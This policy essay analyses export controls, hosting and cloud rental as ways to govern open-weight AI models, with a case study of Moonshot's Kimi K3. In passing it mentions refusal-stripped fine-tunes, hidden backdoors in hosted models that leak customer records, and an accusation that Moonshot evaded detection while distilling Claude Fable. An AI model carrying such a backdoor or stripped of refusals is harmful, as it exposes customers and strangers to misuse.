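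Peng's objection is strong when a foreign developer has already published the weights. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that US regulators cannot directly control a Chinese company's release. The objection doesn't apply to an American developer that hasn't released its model yet, because the government could prevent the first publication. A ban on commercial use would also reduce what a foreign developer could earn from American customers, though it would not stop criminals from using the model.

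China's government may gain more control at this stage than the US government has. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A published model such as Kimi K3 would therefore be exempt. A successor that uses restricted technology might need a licence before its first release, and officials could use that licence to ask for safety tests. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

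### Published weights and hosted models in export law

The United States has never had a working export control on open weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporting them anywhere would have required a licence, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A training run of that size would take 1,000 H100s almost eight years.

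The classification left out open-weight models, partly because nobody can contain a published file. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes this exemption because it left most open-weight development outside the rules. The Trump administration never enforced the classification. In August 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open weights (Export Compliance Daily, *White House Official*, 2025). The November 2026 rule removed the classification. American developers can still publish weights without an export licence, and export law no longer has a specific category for closed weights.

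The government has used licensing to control access to closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The Harvard Law Review identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require a licence from one company without writing a general rule.

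The letter treated an AI model as a controlled item and access to it as an export, and Mayer Brown (2026) found both novel. The department had long held that no export occurs when a foreigner uses software on an American server without downloading it. The Harvard Law Review considers the question unsettled.

The letter still worked because every request to Fable 5 went through systems that Anthropic controlled, which let Anthropic switch the model off for customers around the world. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter could at most have stopped it from distributing more copies.

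Competitors presented the shutdown as a reason to choose models that no government could withdraw. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that Palantir, an American defense contractor, encouraged customers to use open-weight models. If many customers do so, the government will be able to shut off fewer of the models they use.

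Khawam wants officials to apply export controls at the right chokepoints. By the arithmetic above, the best candidate is the supply of large training clusters, because training ties up many chips for a long time. The government might also try sending an American developer an "is informed" letter before the developer publishes a dangerous model. Nobody seems to have tested whether a court would accept that, and the developer could argue that the law leaves it free to publish.

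### Hosting the weights

Hosting can mean storing a model's files or running the model. A download site such as Hugging Face stores the files and lets people copy them. It can track who uploaded a model and how often people download it, but not what they do with it. A cloud provider may run the model on its own accelerators and charge customers for the output. It has a continuing relationship with those customers and can cut them off.

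Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told *Scientific American* that a Chinese developer short of accelerators can publish its weights and "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built ("China's open AI strategy is changing the race"). A developer without enough chips to serve foreign customers may therefore still reach them through American clouds, and controls on the developer's own chips do not prevent this.

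No federal law requires American hosts to test a model or check its developer's tests. The White House came closest in 2025, when it considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped the order.

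A host facing such a rule would have to compare its profit with its expected liability. Suppose a cloud provider earned $20 million a year from a Chinese model and a breach would cost $5 billion. The provider would drop the model if the yearly chance of a breach were 1%, because the expected cost would be $50 million, but would keep it if the chance were 0.1%, which lowers the expected cost to $5 million. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so a cautious provider would probably drop the model, or an insurer would charge as though the higher one were right.

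The proposal was also aimed at security breaches, such as a hidden backdoor that leaked a customer's records, rather than at proliferation. A customer who used the hosted model to write malware for use against strangers would not have breached the host's security. A liability rule for misuse would be closer to what critics of chip sellers want, but it would require hosts to monitor their customers, and many customers choose open-weight models to avoid being monitored.

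It is unclear whether the 2025 proposal would have covered download sites. If a future version covered them and Nvidia completed its purchase of Hugging Face, Nvidia would bear part of the cost of other developers' dangerous models. In response, it could ask for test results before listing a large model. It could also remove foreign models that compete with its own Nemotron models and cite the law as the reason.

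Removing a file from one site has a limited effect, and Alibaba's ModelScope is outside American jurisdiction. A large host can still make a dangerous model harder to find and reject versions fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, though these steps would mostly stop casual users.

### Renting computers to run a model

A cloud provider that runs the model itself receives the prompts and outputs, and can filter or log them if its contracts allow. When a customer rents a bare machine and loads its own copy of the weights, the provider usually sees only the account, the number of accelerators, the hours used and the network traffic.

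A cloud provider can notice little about a small rental. Someone can run Nemotron 3 Super on one accelerator for perhaps $5 an hour, and looks the same to the provider as a student or small business doing so. Kimi K3 needs a larger rental, and a provider could reasonably ask a new customer why it wanted 64 accelerators, though thousands of ordinary companies have good reasons to rent that many.

The November rule applies to running models as well as training them, but its limit is too high to affect most use. Sixty-four H100s come to about 1 million units of processing performance, or 8% of the limit. Even a Chinese military supplier could rent enough chips to run Kimi K3 without triggering this requirement, although other export rules might forbid the sale. The rule does not cover attackers from countries with no arms embargo, however many chips they rent.

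Microsoft's proposal for customer checks, announced in December, would go further because it would cover customers from any country. A US law requiring such checks would apply only to providers that the United States can reach, and a customer who lost access could take the same weights to a provider in another country.

### Private machines

A single 80-gigabyte accelerator can run a 120-billion-parameter model, and smaller or more heavily compressed models run on far cheaper equipment. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop computer launched in 2025 for about $4,000, has 128 gigabytes of memory, which is more than enough to hold the 4-bit weights of Nemotron 3 Super. It is much slower than a data center accelerator, but it may be fast enough for an attacker working alone.

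At this stage, no supplier can see how the model is used. The seller of the computer has no further contact with it, the download site has at most an internet address, and the owner can disconnect the machine. Police can still investigate crimes committed with the model, defenders can repair software, and DNA suppliers can screen orders. These measures work regardless of which model the attacker used, but they are not controls on AI.

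Some people want monitoring built into the chips. Apart from the objections in principle, this would not cover the accelerators that vendors have already sold, which will be able to run today's models for years.

### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Moonshot also released software to make the model run faster and more reliably.

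For eleven days the model was in use but only Moonshot held authorized copies. On July 23, a week after the launch, American and British government testers published a joint evaluation that found its cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire put the gap at about six months and said Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable. The test result and Moonshot's claim could both be true, because a model can match its rivals on general benchmarks and still be worse at hacking.

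The evaluation was reassuring. If the result had been bad, the testers could have warned defenders four days early, but they could not have stopped the release because they had no authority over Moonshot.

By then American officials were accusing Moonshot of breaking the rules. On July 22 Kratsios wrote that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 accelerators and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". American rules bar the sale of that generation of chips to Chinese companies. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable on a large scale and switching its methods of access to avoid detection.

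The two hardware claims differ legally. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy GB300 servers. Renting them in Thailand was probably legal at the time, if the chips had reached Thailand lawfully, because the Commerce Department did not yet claim authority over remote access. Since November, a Thai data center has needed a licence to let Moonshot use more than about 200 of them.

Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used for training. Notebookcheck reported that the company at first neither confirmed nor denied distilling Fable, but that an employee pointed to the two weeks between July 1, when Fable became available, and July 16, when K3 appeared, as the time Moonshot would have had to collect the data and train on it. But customers could also use Fable in the days before June 12, and a developer can add distilled examples late in training. Moonshot later denied that K3 owed its performance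 to distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's own. The government has not published evidence to settle the matter.

Others objected more to the proposed response than to the accusation. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models, and David Sacks wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop", according to The Standard's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge*.

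The administration had several options, most of which it had already considered and dropped in 2025.

| Option | Whom it would affect | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named companies | American companies dealing with Moonshot | Threatened in July; no listing reported |
| Financial sanctions | Anyone paying or investing in Moonshot | Threatened in July; none reported |
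| Liability for hosts | American clouds running Chinese models | Dropped in 2025; not revived |
| Supply-chain rules | American businesses using Chinese models | Draft circulated in 2025, then dropped |
| Official security warning | Businesses choosing a model | Dropped in 2025; agencies issued one about distillation in September 2026 |

These would have worked by making American companies stop hosting, buying or building on the model. That could have mattered for K3, since most companies cannot run a model of that size themselves. Copies already downloaded would have remained.

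Diplomacy may have mattered as much as doubts about whether the measures would work. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* cites a Reuters report that the White House held off on blacklisting DeepSeek and other companies ahead of President Trump's visit to China.

Within five weeks of Kratsios's accusation, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 on their clouds, China Money Network reported. It wanted up to 30% of the revenue. A cloud provider can usually download open weights and run them without paying, so Moonshot was presumably also offering technical support or usage rights beyond those in the model's licence.

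In the talks, the three largest American cloud providers had the kind of leverage that supporters of supplier regulation have in mind. They could have made safety tests a condition of hosting K3, and Moonshot would have had a strong financial reason to agree. No report of the talks mentions such a condition.

The government's main action, in November, concerned the chips for future models rather than K3 itself. It may have less effect than it would have had a year earlier. Alibaba's cloud division has K3 running on its own Zhenwu M890 accelerators, and engineers have adapted it to Huawei's Ascend 910C. Running a model is easier than training one, but if Moonshot can train a successor on chips like these, American suppliers will have no part in making it.
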